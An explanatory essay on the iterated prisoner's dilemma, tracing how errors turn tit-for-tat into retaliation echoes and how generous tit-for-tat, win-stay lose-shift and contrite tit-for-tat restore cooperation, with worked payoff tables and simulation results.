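# How mistakes turn tit-for-tat into repeated retaliation, and what this means for cooperation among AI agents

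## Axelrod's tournaments and what one mistake does to tit-for-tat

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, yet both players do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The political scientist Robert Axelrod popularized the repeated version of the game. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) gives the example of two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain if both removed their barriers, but a country that removes its barrier alone hurts its own economy.

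Four payoffs define the game. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Mutual cooperation gives each player the reward R, and mutual defection gives each the punishment P. The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. They also satisfy 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Axelrod used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these numbers, defection earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

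Two self-interested players who meet once will therefore both defect. They will also defect in every round if they know how many rounds there are. Nothing follows the last round to discourage defection, so both defect there, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. When the iterated prisoner's dilemma has no known end, a player can answer a defection in later rounds, and cooperation becomes possible. The best-known rule for this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod proved that when everyone uses tit-for-tat and nobody makes mistakes, no player can gain by switching to another rule, provided future payoffs matter enough. With the payoffs above, a two-thirds chance of another round after each one is sufficient.

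Real interactions include mistakes, which the literature calls noise: random errors that make the move played, or the move seen, differ from the move intended. In an implementation error, a player intends one move but plays another, and both players see what happened. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, give the example of someone who cannot answer an e-mail because the local network is down. In a perception error, a player sees a move that the other did not make, and the other does not know it. Van Lange and colleagues found that noise lowered people's cooperation with a partner who followed tit-for-tat.

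### The two tournaments

Axelrod's computer tournaments had no noise of either kind. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports the first, for which Axelrod recruited mainly experts in game theory. They submitted fourteen programs, and he added a fifteenth that moved at random. Each program played five games of 200 moves against every other program and against a copy of itself. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest program and came first with an average of 504.5 points a game. The runner-up scored 500.4. Two players who cooperate throughout a game get 600 points each.

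Axelrod's second tournament, reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), had 62 entries from six countries, plus a random program as before. Axelrod gave entrants the results of the first tournament so that they could design their programs with those results in mind. The announced rules replaced the fixed game length with a 0.346% chance that a game would end after any given move. In practice, Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair. Only Rapoport entered tit-for-tat, as he had in the first tournament, and it won again, with 434.7 points a game compared with 433.9 for the second-placed program. Full cooperation would have earned 453 points a game.

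A margin of less than a point could be due to luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original Fortran code of the entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat finished first in 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, which came third in 1980, won 31%. Tit-for-tat was therefore the most likely winner in that field, but different random numbers could have produced another winner.

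Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to a few traits. It is "nice", meaning it is never the first to defect. In the second tournament, all but one of the top fifteen entries were nice, and all but one of the bottom fifteen were not. Tit-for-tat is also retaliatory, because it answers a defection at once, and forgiving, because after one answering defection it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does. Axelrod also praised its simplicity and lack of envy. Tit-for-tat never scores more than its opponent in a match. It won by collecting close to 3 points a round from many partners, so anything that interrupts mutual cooperation can lower its total.

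### The match against JOSS

One entry in the first tournament, JOSS, regularly interrupted cooperation. Named after its author, Johann Joss, it played tit-for-tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after the other player cooperated. It behaved like a tit-for-tat player that often defects by mistake but never cooperates by mistake, though JOSS's defections were part of its design.

Axelrod printed the full record of one 200-move game between JOSS and tit-for-tat. Both cooperated for five moves. On move 6 JOSS made one of its random defections. On move 7 tit-for-tat copied that defection while JOSS, copying tit-for-tat's last move, cooperated. They kept alternating, with JOSS defecting on even moves and tit-for-tat on odd ones, a pattern Axelrod called an echo. Then, on move 25, when it was JOSS's turn to cooperate, JOSS made a second random defection. Both players had defected in the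 same round, so each copied the other's defection and neither cooperated again.

The final score was 236 for tit-for-tat and 241 for JOSS. Nearly three-quarters of each total came from the 176 rounds of mutual defection, in which each player earned one point per round. JOSS won, but it scored 359 points fewer than it would have with steady cooperation.

Axelrod explained that many entrants had looked only one or two steps ahead. They counted the immediate gain from a defection, and often the cost of the other player's answer, but overlooked how their own program would respond to that answer. A program that retaliates against retaliation is in effect punishing itself, because the other player answers in turn a move or so later. The sample program that Axelrod mailed to prospective entrants defected only after two defections in a row, so an isolated defection never set off repeated retaliation.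 It would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it.

The second tournament showed that this kind of patience could be exploited. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered the same rule, under the name tit for two tats, and it came 24th. One of its opponents, an entry called TESTER, looked for lenient partners and defected against them every other move. Because TESTER never defected twice in a row, tit for two tats never retaliated.

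### One error between two tit-for-tat players

A single accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players does the same kind of damage as JOSS's deliberate defections, even though neither player is greedy. In the match below, player A defects by mistake in round 3, and neither player makes another mistake.

| Round | A plays | B plays | Points to A | Points to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
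| 2 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | D (error) | C | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | C | D | 0 | 5 |

In round 4, B copies A's accidental defection from round 3, while A copies B's cooperation. In round 5, A copies B's defection, and B copies A's cooperation. This retaliation echo continues until the match ends, with exactly one player defecting in each round. Each player averages (T + S)/2 = 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The condition 2R > T + S, which is meant to make taking turns defecting worse than mutual cooperation, also ensures that an echo lowers both players' average scores.

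Strict tit-for-tat cannot end the echo, because its only input is the other player's last move. It therefore cannot distinguish a first offence from a reply, or an accident from a policy. Misreading a move also produces the same pattern as making the wrong one. If A had played correctly in round 3 but misread B's cooperation as a defection, A would have defected deliberately in round 4, B would have copied that in round 5, and the same alternation would have begun one round later. Each player would then believe that the other had defected first.

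It takes a second error to bring about mutual defection. In round 7 of the match above, A is due to defect and B to cooperate. If A cooperates by mistake, both players go on cooperating. If B defects by mistake, both go on defecting, as in the game with JOSS from move 25. The two mistakes are equally likely. A pair stuck in mutual defection also needs an error to get out, and a single accidental cooperation only starts another echo. Returning to mutual cooperation takes a second accidental cooperation in a later round, unless both players err in the same round. The defection spiral is this wider loss of cooperation, in which further errors turn echoes into stretches of mutual defection.

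### Molander's diagnosis

Five years after the tournaments, Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that, because of this process, tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". He used a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present one. This fits tit-for-tat exactly, because a player's next move depends only on the last round.

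Let ε be the error rate, the chance per player and per round that an intended move is flipped. A round has four possible outcomes: CC, CD, DC and DD, with A's move written first. If nobody errs, CC leads to CC, DD leads to DD, and CD and DC lead to each other. Errors add the remaining possibilities:

| From | to CC | to CD | to DC | to DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1−ε)² | ε(1−ε) | ε(1−ε) | ε² |
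| CD | ε(1−ε) | ε² | (1−ε)² | ε(1−ε) |
| DC | ε(1−ε) | (1−ε)² | ε² | ε(1−ε) |
| DD | ε² | ε(1−ε) | ε(1−ε) | (1−ε)² |

Each row adds up to 1 because one of the four outcomes must come next. Each column also adds up to 1, so if the four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. The chance of CC in the next round, for example, is a quarter of the first column's sum, or one quarter. When ε is strictly between zero and one, every entry in the table is positive, so any outcome can follow any other. A chain of that kind has only one set of long-run shares, here one quarter each, and approaches it from any starting point.

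Two tit-for-tat players who sometimes err will spend about a quarter of a very long match in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in echoes, where one cooperates while the other defects. Their average payoff is (R + S + T + P)/4, or 2.25 points a round, compared with 3 for players who never err. This long-run average doesn't depend on the error rate, so players who err once in a million moves get the same 2.25 as players who err on every third move.

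Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, obtained the same average and noted that the opening move does not affect it over an infinitely long noisy match, although tit-for-tat's friendly start mattered a great deal in the tournaments. They also calculated that tit-for-tat earns about R + ε(2T + S − 3R) against a player who always tries to cooperate, which is 3.01 points a round at a 1% error rate. Errors don't lower its score there because the partner never retaliates. The average falls to 2.25 in self-play, a match between two players who use the same strategy, because both tit-for-tat players retaliate. If everyone adopts tit-for-tat, every match is self-play.

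A tit-for-tat player earns the same 2.25 against an opponent who tosses a coin each round. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, tested this equivalence by simulating 500-round matches at noise levels between 0 and 1. She compared average scores in matches between two tit-for-tat players with those in matches between tit-for-tat and a random player. The results supported Molander's claim that, even when mistakes are rare, two tit-for-tat players eventually do no better than one facing a random opponent.

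### How long "eventually" is

Everything in Molander's result is a statement about long games, and a simple calculation gives the time scale. A's move in round 10 is a copy of B's move in round 9, which was a copy of A's move in round 8, and so on back to an intended cooperation in round 1. At each link an error may flip the move. Two flips cancel, so the move in round t is a cooperation exactly when the number of flips along the way is even. The chance of that is

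1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2ε)^t.

At ε = 0.01, this is 91% in round 10, 68% in round 50 and 51% in round 200. At ε = 0.001, it is still about 84% in round 200 and reaches 51% only in about round 2,000. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the decline take about ten times as long but does not change the level at which it ends.

In a match of fixed length, the damage therefore depends on the error rate. Over 200 rounds, two tit-for-tat players average about 2.46 points a round at a 1% error rate and about 2.90 at 0.1%. The higher rate causes most of the loss that mistakes can cause, and the lower rate causes little of it. In a game with a two-thirds chance of continuing after each round, the minimum for tit-for-tat to sustain itself at these payoffs, a match lasts three rounds on average, and a 1% error rate would have little effect. Rare mistakes have more time to undo reciprocity in the long relationships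 that make it worthwhile.

### Tournaments with errors

Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive any given choice. Players defected much more, as he had expected, but to his surprise tit-for-tat still came first. Single misunderstandings led it into long runs of alternating retaliation, which another misunderstanding often ended. Many of the other programs were less forgiving and recovered less often. One of them, Friedman's, never cooperated again after the other side defected once, so mistaking a single cooperative move for a defection would make it defect for the rest of the game.

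This is compatible with Molander's result, because a tournament measures rank. Tit-for-tat can lose a good part of its score to noise and still finish first if its rivals lose more. Its rank therefore depends on its rivals, and the second tournament had a different field. When Knight and colleagues reran that tournament with 1% of moves flipped, tit-for-tat fell from 1st to 28th of 63. The average cooperation rate dropped from 75% to 65%, and an entry that had finished 47th in 1980 took first place. Knight and colleagues flipped the moves themselves, whereas Axelrod had altered what players saw, but that difference matters little for tit-for-tat. The change of opponents more likely explains why the two results differ.

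Two features of the new opponents seem to have mattered. Programs that cooperated somewhat less than their partners gained from the noise. The winner cooperated in 61% of rounds and tit-for-tat in 70%. Some entrants had also read Axelrod's account of echoes and designed their programs to escape them. Borufsen's program played much like tit-for-tat but had mechanisms for escaping both alternating and mutual defection. These gave it no advantage over tit-for-tat in the original, error-free tournament, but with 1% noise it finished well ahead. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, since many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned errors.

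*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) lists three ways of coping with noise that researchers had identified. The first, which Molander proposed, is to add generosity to reciprocity. The second is to add contrition to it. The third is to replace tit-for-tat with a rule that changes its move whenever the last payoff was low.

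## Generous tit-for-tat: how much forgiveness is safe

Molander's remedy is for a tit-for-tat player to sometimes cooperate after the other player defects. A run of retaliation then ends the first time either player does this, without needing another error to stop it. Molander also showed that a player can forgive some defections without being open to exploitation, as long as it forgives less often than a certain limit.

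Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it forgives a defection with a fixed probability q. It is one of the reactive strategies, written (p, q), where p is the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates and q is the probability of cooperating after a defection. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0), always defecting is (0, 0), and generous tit-for-tat is (1, q). It forgives at random, so a partner cannot time its defections to go unpunished, as TESTER did against tit for two tats.

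### Deriving the limit

Suppose that B plays generous tit-for-tat, A wants to take advantage of it, and, for now, neither makes errors. B's next move depends only on A's last move, so in the long run A can do no better than the best of three patterns: always cooperating, always defecting, or alternating between the two. Always cooperating earns R per round, and B is safe if neither of the other patterns earns more.

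If A defects once and then cooperates, A gains T − R in the round of the defection. In the next round B retaliates with probability 1 − q, and A gets S instead of R. A has cooperated in that round, so B cooperates again in the one after. The defection does not pay, however often A repeats it, if

T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S), which means q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

If A always defects, A gets T when B forgives and P when B does not, an average of qT + (1 − q)P. This is no more than R if

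q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

The largest safe forgiveness probability is the smaller of the two limits:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives Molander's formula in an equivalent form. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is 1/3 against an occasional defector and 1/2 against a constant defector. The lower limit applies, so a player can safely forgive up to one defection in three. If mutual defection gave each player 2.5 points instead of 1, the limit against a constant defector would fall to 1/5 and would apply instead.

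### What forgiveness gains and what it risks

At an error rate of 1%, forgiving a third of defections recovers nearly everything that tit-for-tat loses. If A defects by accident, B retaliates with probability 2/3, A answers that retaliation with probability 2/3, and so on. The expected number of further defections is 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2, so each error leads to about three defections, counting the error itself. Since players err on 1% of their moves, about 3% of all moves are defections.

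The exact figure is close to this. Errors change the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates (p) from 1 to 0.99, and after the other player defects (q) from 1/3 to about 0.337. When the strategy plays itself, each player cooperates in q/(1 − p + q) of rounds, or 97.1%. Both cooperate in about 94.3% of rounds and exactly one defects in 5.6%, so each averages 2.97 points a round.

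The table compares different levels of forgiveness. The columns for self-play assume a 1% error rate, while the last two ignore errors.

| Forgiveness q | Further defections per error | Cooperation in self-play | Points in self-play | Points for a partner who defects every other round | Points for a partner who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | until another error | 50% | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
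| 0.1 | 9 | 92% | 2.91 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 97% | 2.97 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 98% | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| 1 (always cooperates) | 0 | 99% | 2.99 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

A little forgiveness brings most of the benefit. A player who forgives one defection in ten averages 2.91 points in self-play and keeps a wide margin against exploiters. Raising the forgiveness rate q to the limit of one third adds only 0.06 points and removes that margin. Errors lower the limit slightly, so the safe value is a little below one third. At a 1% error rate, a partner who tries to defect every other round earns 2.98 points against a player with q = 1/3, compared with 2.97 for one who always tries to cooperate.

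### How generosity takes over a population

Molander's formula compares pairs of players but doesn't explain how generous players could become common in a population that starts with all kinds of strategies. The mathematicians Nowak and Sigmund studied this question in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), using a computer simulation with Axelrod's payoffs.

They drew 99 reactive strategies at random, with p and q between 0 and 1, and added (0.99, 0.01), which is tit-for-tat with a 1% error rate. All 100 strategies began with equal shares of the population. Each played infinitely long matches against the others, and its share then grew or shrank according to its average payoff.

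Grim (1996) points out in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* that without errors, tit-for-tat would have blocked any move toward generosity. Tit-for-tat players who never err have nothing to forgive, so a generous player among them would score exactly the same as everyone else.

At first, the strategies closest to always defecting spread rapidly through the population by exploiting players who cooperated too readily. As those players disappeared, the defectors were left to play each other, and tit-for-tat, by then a small minority, grew and displaced them. Finally, the strategy closest to (1, 1/3) replaced tit-for-tat, and the population stopped changing. According to the Discover magazine article *Forgiveness Math*, the turn to tit-for-tat came after about 100 generations and the turn to generosity after about 300.

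Nowak and Sigmund discovered tit-for-tat's role partly by accident. In their first runs, generous strategies always won, but Nowak's homemade random number generator was biased and produced tit-for-tat too often. After he fixed it, the population consistently ended in defection. Cooperation returned only when they deliberately added tit-for-tat as about 1% of the population. Sigmund told Discover that tit-for-tat was like the police, which are good to have around but not a good thing to be.

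Generous players struggle to spread among defectors unless tit-for-tat spreads first. A generous player that forgives a third of defections (q = 1/3) averages only 0.67 points a round against a constant defector, because it scores nothing in the rounds when it cooperates. Defectors average 1 point against each other and 2.33 against generous players. In a population of only these two types, generous players outscore defectors only if they make up more than a third of it. Tit-for-tat rarely cooperates with defectors, so in a population of only tit-for-tat players and defectors, with a 1% error rate on both sides, it outscores them once it makes up about 0.8% of the population.

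Once the defectors are gone, strict tit-for-tat does worse than the generous version. Tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points against each other, while a lone generous player among them averages about 2.92, because its forgiveness ends the repeated retaliation. Generous players can therefore spread from very small numbers, as long as other players have already eliminated the defectors.

Grim repeated the simulation with 121 evenly spaced strategies and found that the last stage happened in steps. Tit-for-tat had eliminated the defectors by the 250th generation. Over the following thousands of generations, (0.99, 0.1) replaced it, then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.99, 0.3), where the process stopped. This fits the formula. Until forgiveness reaches the limit, a player gains by being somewhat more forgiving than its partners, because ending an echo sooner is worth more than the retaliation it gives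 up.

In the same run, (0.99, 0.3) fell to less than a trillionth of its original share before recovering. The model allows a strategy to survive as a tiny fraction of an individual, but Grim estimated that a real population would have needed hundreds of trillions of members for the strategy to survive.

The value of one third also depends on everyone playing everyone else. Grim put the players on a grid, where each played only its neighbors and copied any neighbor that scored higher. The best strategy there forgave two thirds of defections, probably because generous players on a grid mostly meet other generous players.

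### Whether a generous population lasts

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved part of the 1992 result for a simpler population of constant defectors, near-tit-for-tat players and generous players. If q is below Molander's limit but not too close to zero, the generous players eliminate the other two types for a range of starting populations. If q is somewhat above the limit, then with Axelrod's payoffs the generous players can still outlast the defectors, but they share the population with near-tit-for-tat players, who benefit from the extra forgiveness.

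Neither model includes mutation, so a strategy that has disappeared never comes back. Imhof and Nowak added mutation in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of direct reciprocity* (2010). *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* describes their method: new mutants can come from anywhere in the space of strategies, and each has some probability of taking over a finite population. According to Wolfe and Plotkin's *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), tit-for-tat still helps generous strategies spread, but the population does not stay generous and instead cycles between cooperation and defection indefinitely.

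Generous tit-for-tat is vulnerable because it does not stop more generous strategies from spreading. At a 1% error rate, a player who always tries to cooperate earns 2.97 points a round among generous players with q = 1/3, the same as the generous players earn with each other. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become common by chance. A defector then collects 5 points a round from each of them, so defection spreads, and cooperation does not recover until tit-for-tat spreads again. This is a serious objection to treating generous tit-for-tat as the end point of evolution, but not to Molander's claim that a generous player is safe from exploitation by its partner.

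### Selfish learners

In all of these models, players copy or inherit successful strategies. Many artificial agents instead learn by adjusting their own behavior in small steps toward a higher payoff. In October 2026, Wolfe and Plotkin showed that a population of such learners can also reach generous tit-for-tat if some learn more slowly than others.

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each starting with its own random p and q. A player who cooperates loses c = 1/2 and gives the other player b = 1, and the error rate is 0.1%. In this game both of Molander's limits equal 1 − c/b, or one half. At every step, each learner changes its p and q in the direction that would raise its average payoff against the whole population fastest, and its learning rate determines how far it moves. They compared a population in which everyone had a learning rate of 0.2 with one whose rates ranged from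 0.01 to 0.39.

With equal rates, everyone ended up always defecting and scored close to zero, but with varied rates the population approached generous tit-for-tat and scored nearly 0.5 points a round, the score for full cooperation.

Both populations first move toward defection. If a learner cooperates more often, its partner's cooperation rises by p − q times as much, where p and q are the partner's. The extra cooperation benefits the learner only if p − q exceeds c/b, which is one half here. In a random population p − q averages zero, so at first every learner gains by cooperating less, whatever its partner just did.

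When all learners adapt at the same rate, they lose their willingness to return cooperation at the same time. When rates vary, the fast learners become defectors while some slow ones have barely changed, so the slow ones do most of their learning against defectors. Forgiving a defector greatly lowers a learner's payoff, but willingness to return cooperation has almost no effect on it when hardly anyone cooperates. In a population of only defectors, the willingness to forgive, q, falls 999 times as fast as the willingness to return cooperation, p. Slow learners that started with a high p therefore end up close to tit-for-tat. Their presence makes cooperation advantageous for others, and once strict reciprocity is common, forgiveness becomes advantageous too. The sequence is much the same as in Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, except that tit-for-tat arises through learning instead of being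 added by hand.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by switching the learning rates partway through, when forgiveness had collapsed throughout both populations. The population that started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after they made the rates equal, provided the new rates were low enough. The population that started with equal rates still ended in defection after they varied the rates. The outcome depended on how many reciprocators were left at the time of the switch.

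They also ran 500 simulations for each kind of population in which they shifted a random fraction of the learners by random amounts after the population had reached generous tit-for-tat. All the learners returned to almost always answering cooperation with cooperation in every simulation with varied rates, but none ever did with equal rates. Recovery matters because moving even one learner can upset the generous state.

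The result has limits. Outcomes were mixed in populations of ten learners, and some ratios of benefit to cost were too low for any spread of learning rates to sustain cooperation. Small random disturbances to the learning also led a large population with equal rates to generosity, but two noisy learners on their own still ended in mutual defection. The findings do not overturn the objection about cycles, because a one-off disturbance is a milder test than continual mutation.

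### People playing with errors

People face the same problem with less information than these learners have. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money at Harvard. After each round the match continued with probability 7/8, so matches averaged about eight rounds. In the main treatments, a computer flipped each intended move with probability 1/8. Players were told when their own move had been flipped, but not when their partner's had. These implementation errors were far more frequent than the errors in the examples above.

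A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points depending on the treatment, so the benefit-to-cost ratio was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. At the lowest ratio, cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. At the higher ratios, they cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds.

Errors made people slower to retaliate. Fudenberg and colleagues measured how often players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection. At the highest ratio, 42% did so without errors, 77% at an error rate of 1/16, and 66% at 1/8. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident.

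To see whether patience led to higher scores, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people had used in their last four matches, then calculated how each strategy would do on average against that mix. The table gives expected points per match at an error rate of 1/8.

| Strategy | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit 4 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |
| Never cooperate again after one defection | 3.02 | 23.99 |
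| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Tit for two tats | 1.53 | 29.67 |

At the lowest ratio, more forgiving strategies did worse, but at the highest they did better. There, tit for two tats earned more than any other strategy in use, but only about 2% more than tit-for-tat. In matches of eight rounds, repeated retaliation has little time to do damage, and the players who lost heavily were those who never forgave or never cooperated. Even so, an estimated 23% of players always defected. Many of them had hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it paid.

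This is evidence for forgiveness in general more than for Molander's version of it. Fudenberg and colleagues found that most of the patience came from people remembering more than one round and waiting for a second or third defection, rather than forgiving at random. Opponents can exploit that waiting, much as TESTER did. A player who defected in the first round and then played tit for two tats would have earned 29.73 points, slightly more than anyone else, but nobody seems to have tried it. The researchers also found nobody using win-stay lose-shift, which repeats a move that scored well and changes one that scored badly. It would have earned 25.36 points against these opponents, well below tit-for-tat's score.

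## Win-stay lose-shift and contrite tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat ends an echo by chance, so its length varies. Two other rules normally restore cooperation within two rounds of an error when both players use them. Unlike strict tit-for-tat, they depend on the player's own last move as well as the other player's.

Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a win (T or R, worth 5 or 3 points with the standard payoffs) and switches after a loss (P or S, worth 1 or 0). It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

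### One error between two win-stay lose-shift players

In the match below, A defects by mistake in round 3.

| Round | A plays | B plays | Points to A | Points to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | D (error) | C | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | C | C | 3 | 3 |

A earned 5 points in round 3, so A defects again. B earned nothing, so B switches to defection. In round 4 both earn 1 point, so both switch back to cooperation. Over rounds 3 and 4, A gets 6 points, the same as for two rounds of cooperation, while B gets 1 point instead of 6.

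Under win-stay lose-shift, each error leads to three defections, counting the error itself. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 also averages three, but under win-stay lose-shift two of them occur in the same round. A round of mutual defection earns the pair 4 points less than mutual cooperation, while a round with one defector earns them only 1 point less. At a 1% error rate, win-stay lose-shift therefore averages 2.95 points in self-play, slightly less than the 2.97 of generous tit-for-tat and far more than the 2.25 of strict tit-for-tat.

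### Nowak and Sigmund's simulations

Axelrod notes in his 1997 book *The Complexity of Cooperation* that Rapoport and Chammah described the rule in 1965 and called it Simpleton because of its many shortcomings. Nowak and Sigmund revived it in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993).

Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation included only reactive strategies, which ignore the player's own last move. Their new simulations used memory-one strategies, which depend on what both players did in the previous round. Each strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each payoff the player could have received in that round, in the order R, S, T, P. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and win-stay lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1). To represent errors, they kept every probability at least slightly away from 0 and 1.

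*Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) describes the 40 simulation runs, each of which began with a population that cooperated at random half of the time. About once every 100 generations, a few players with a new, randomly drawn strategy joined. Strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs and dropped out when their share fell below 0.1%. In more than 80% of the runs, a strategy close to win-stay lose-shift eventually took over. Brembs names generous tit-for-tat as the other final outcome.

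In one run, constant defectors dominated until a strategy close to tit-for-tat spread at around generation 92,000. Generous tit-for-tat soon replaced it, and still more forgiving strategies then drifted in. Defectors exploited them, and the population settled on a rule that never returns to cooperation after a defection. Tit-for-tat displaced this rule too, but this time its successor was (0.999, 0.001, 0.007, 0.946), a close relative of win-stay lose-shift. That strategy was still dominant when the run reached ten million generations.

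Nowak and Sigmund attributed the rule's success to its ability to correct mistakes and to exploit unconditional cooperators. If a win-stay lose-shift player defects by accident against someone who always cooperates, the defection earns 5 points, so the player keeps defecting until another error changes the pattern. Over a long match with rare errors, the player defects in half of the rounds and averages 4 points, while the cooperator averages 1.5.

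This protects the whole population. Unconditional cooperators open the way for defectors in a generous tit-for-tat population, but among win-stay lose-shift players they score only about half as much as everyone else, so they remain rare.

### The payoff condition

Constant defectors are a more serious threat. A win-stay lose-shift player facing one cooperates and earns 0, switches to defection and earns 1, then switches back to cooperation. The defector exploits the player every second round and averages (T + P)/2 per round, while the player averages (P + S)/2, or half a point.

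Imhof and colleagues worked out when win-stay lose-shift prevails despite this. They modeled a finite population with rare errors in which players used one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift. Strategies with higher payoffs tended to spread, and occasionally a player switched to a strategy at random. When such switches are very rare and the population is large, it spends nearly all its time with everyone using the same strategy. For payoffs like the standard ones, that strategy is win-stay lose-shift if

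R > (T + P)/2,

and always defecting if R is less than (T + P)/2. The condition compares what win-stay lose-shift players earn with each other and what a defector earns from them.

In the simpler game where cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other's by b, the condition becomes b > 2c. Imhof and colleagues calculated how much of the time a population of 10,000 would use each strategy. With b = 1.5c, it always defected 97% of the time, and with b = 2.5c, it used win-stay lose-shift 97% of the time. Tit-for-tat never accounted for more than 2%, but it displaced defectors, so win-stay lose-shift players only had to resist them once established. Without tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift players had to displace the defectors themselves, which required b to exceed a threshold of at least 3c.

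Adding generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 changed the result mainly near the threshold. At b = 2c, the population divided its time almost equally between generous tit-for-tat and defection. At b = 2.5c, it still spent 93% of the time using win-stay lose-shift.

*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern among the 16 memory-one strategies that don't randomize. When the cost of cooperating was a fifth of its benefit, win-stay lose-shift was the most common strategy, at 26%. When the cost was three fifths of the benefit, win-stay lose-shift fell to 8%, and always defecting was the most common, at 27%.

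With the standard payoffs, (5 + 1)/2 = 3 = R, which is exactly on the boundary, so the outcome depends on errors. At a 1% error rate, a lone defector among win-stay lose-shift players averages 2.985 points per round, while the others average 2.95 with each other, so defectors can spread.

Brembs notes that a slightly changed rule, (0.999, 0.001, 0.001, 0.995), resists constant defectors. It returns to cooperation after mutual defection 99.5% of the time, instead of the 99.9% that errors alone would produce, so a defector gets slightly fewer chances to exploit the player. At the standard payoffs, any probability below about 99.55% is enough. The winner in the run described above was well below that, at 94.6%.

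### A partner who plays tit-for-tat

Two win-stay lose-shift players recover quickly from an error because both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the round after that. A tit-for-tat partner responds differently. In this example, the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake in round 3.

| Round | Win-stay lose-shift plays | Tit-for-tat plays | Points to win-stay lose-shift | Points to tit-for-tat |
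|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | D (error) | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | C | D | 0 | 5 |

After the mutual defection in round 5, the win-stay lose-shift player returns to cooperation, but the tit-for-tat player defects again, copying the other's last move. Round 6 therefore repeats round 3, and the three-round cycle continues until another error. Each player earns 6 points per cycle, an average of 2 a round, which is less than the 2.5 that two tit-for-tat players average during an echo. An accidental defection by the win-stay lose-shift player leads to the same cycle.

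Some later errors end the cycle. For example, if the win-stay lose-shift player cooperates by mistake in round 4, both players cooperate from then on. In a very long match with rare errors, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation and three quarters in the cycle. Both players therefore average 2.25 points, the figure Imhof and colleagues give, and do no better than two tit-for-tat players.

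### Contrite tit-for-tat

Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, is tit-for-tat with a record of who is at fault. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) defines the strategy using each player's "standing", which is either good or bad.

Both players start in good standing. A player who cooperates is in good standing afterwards, but one who defects is in bad standing unless the defection was justified, meaning that the defector was in good standing and the other player was not. A contrite tit-for-tat player defects only when defection is justified and otherwise cooperates.

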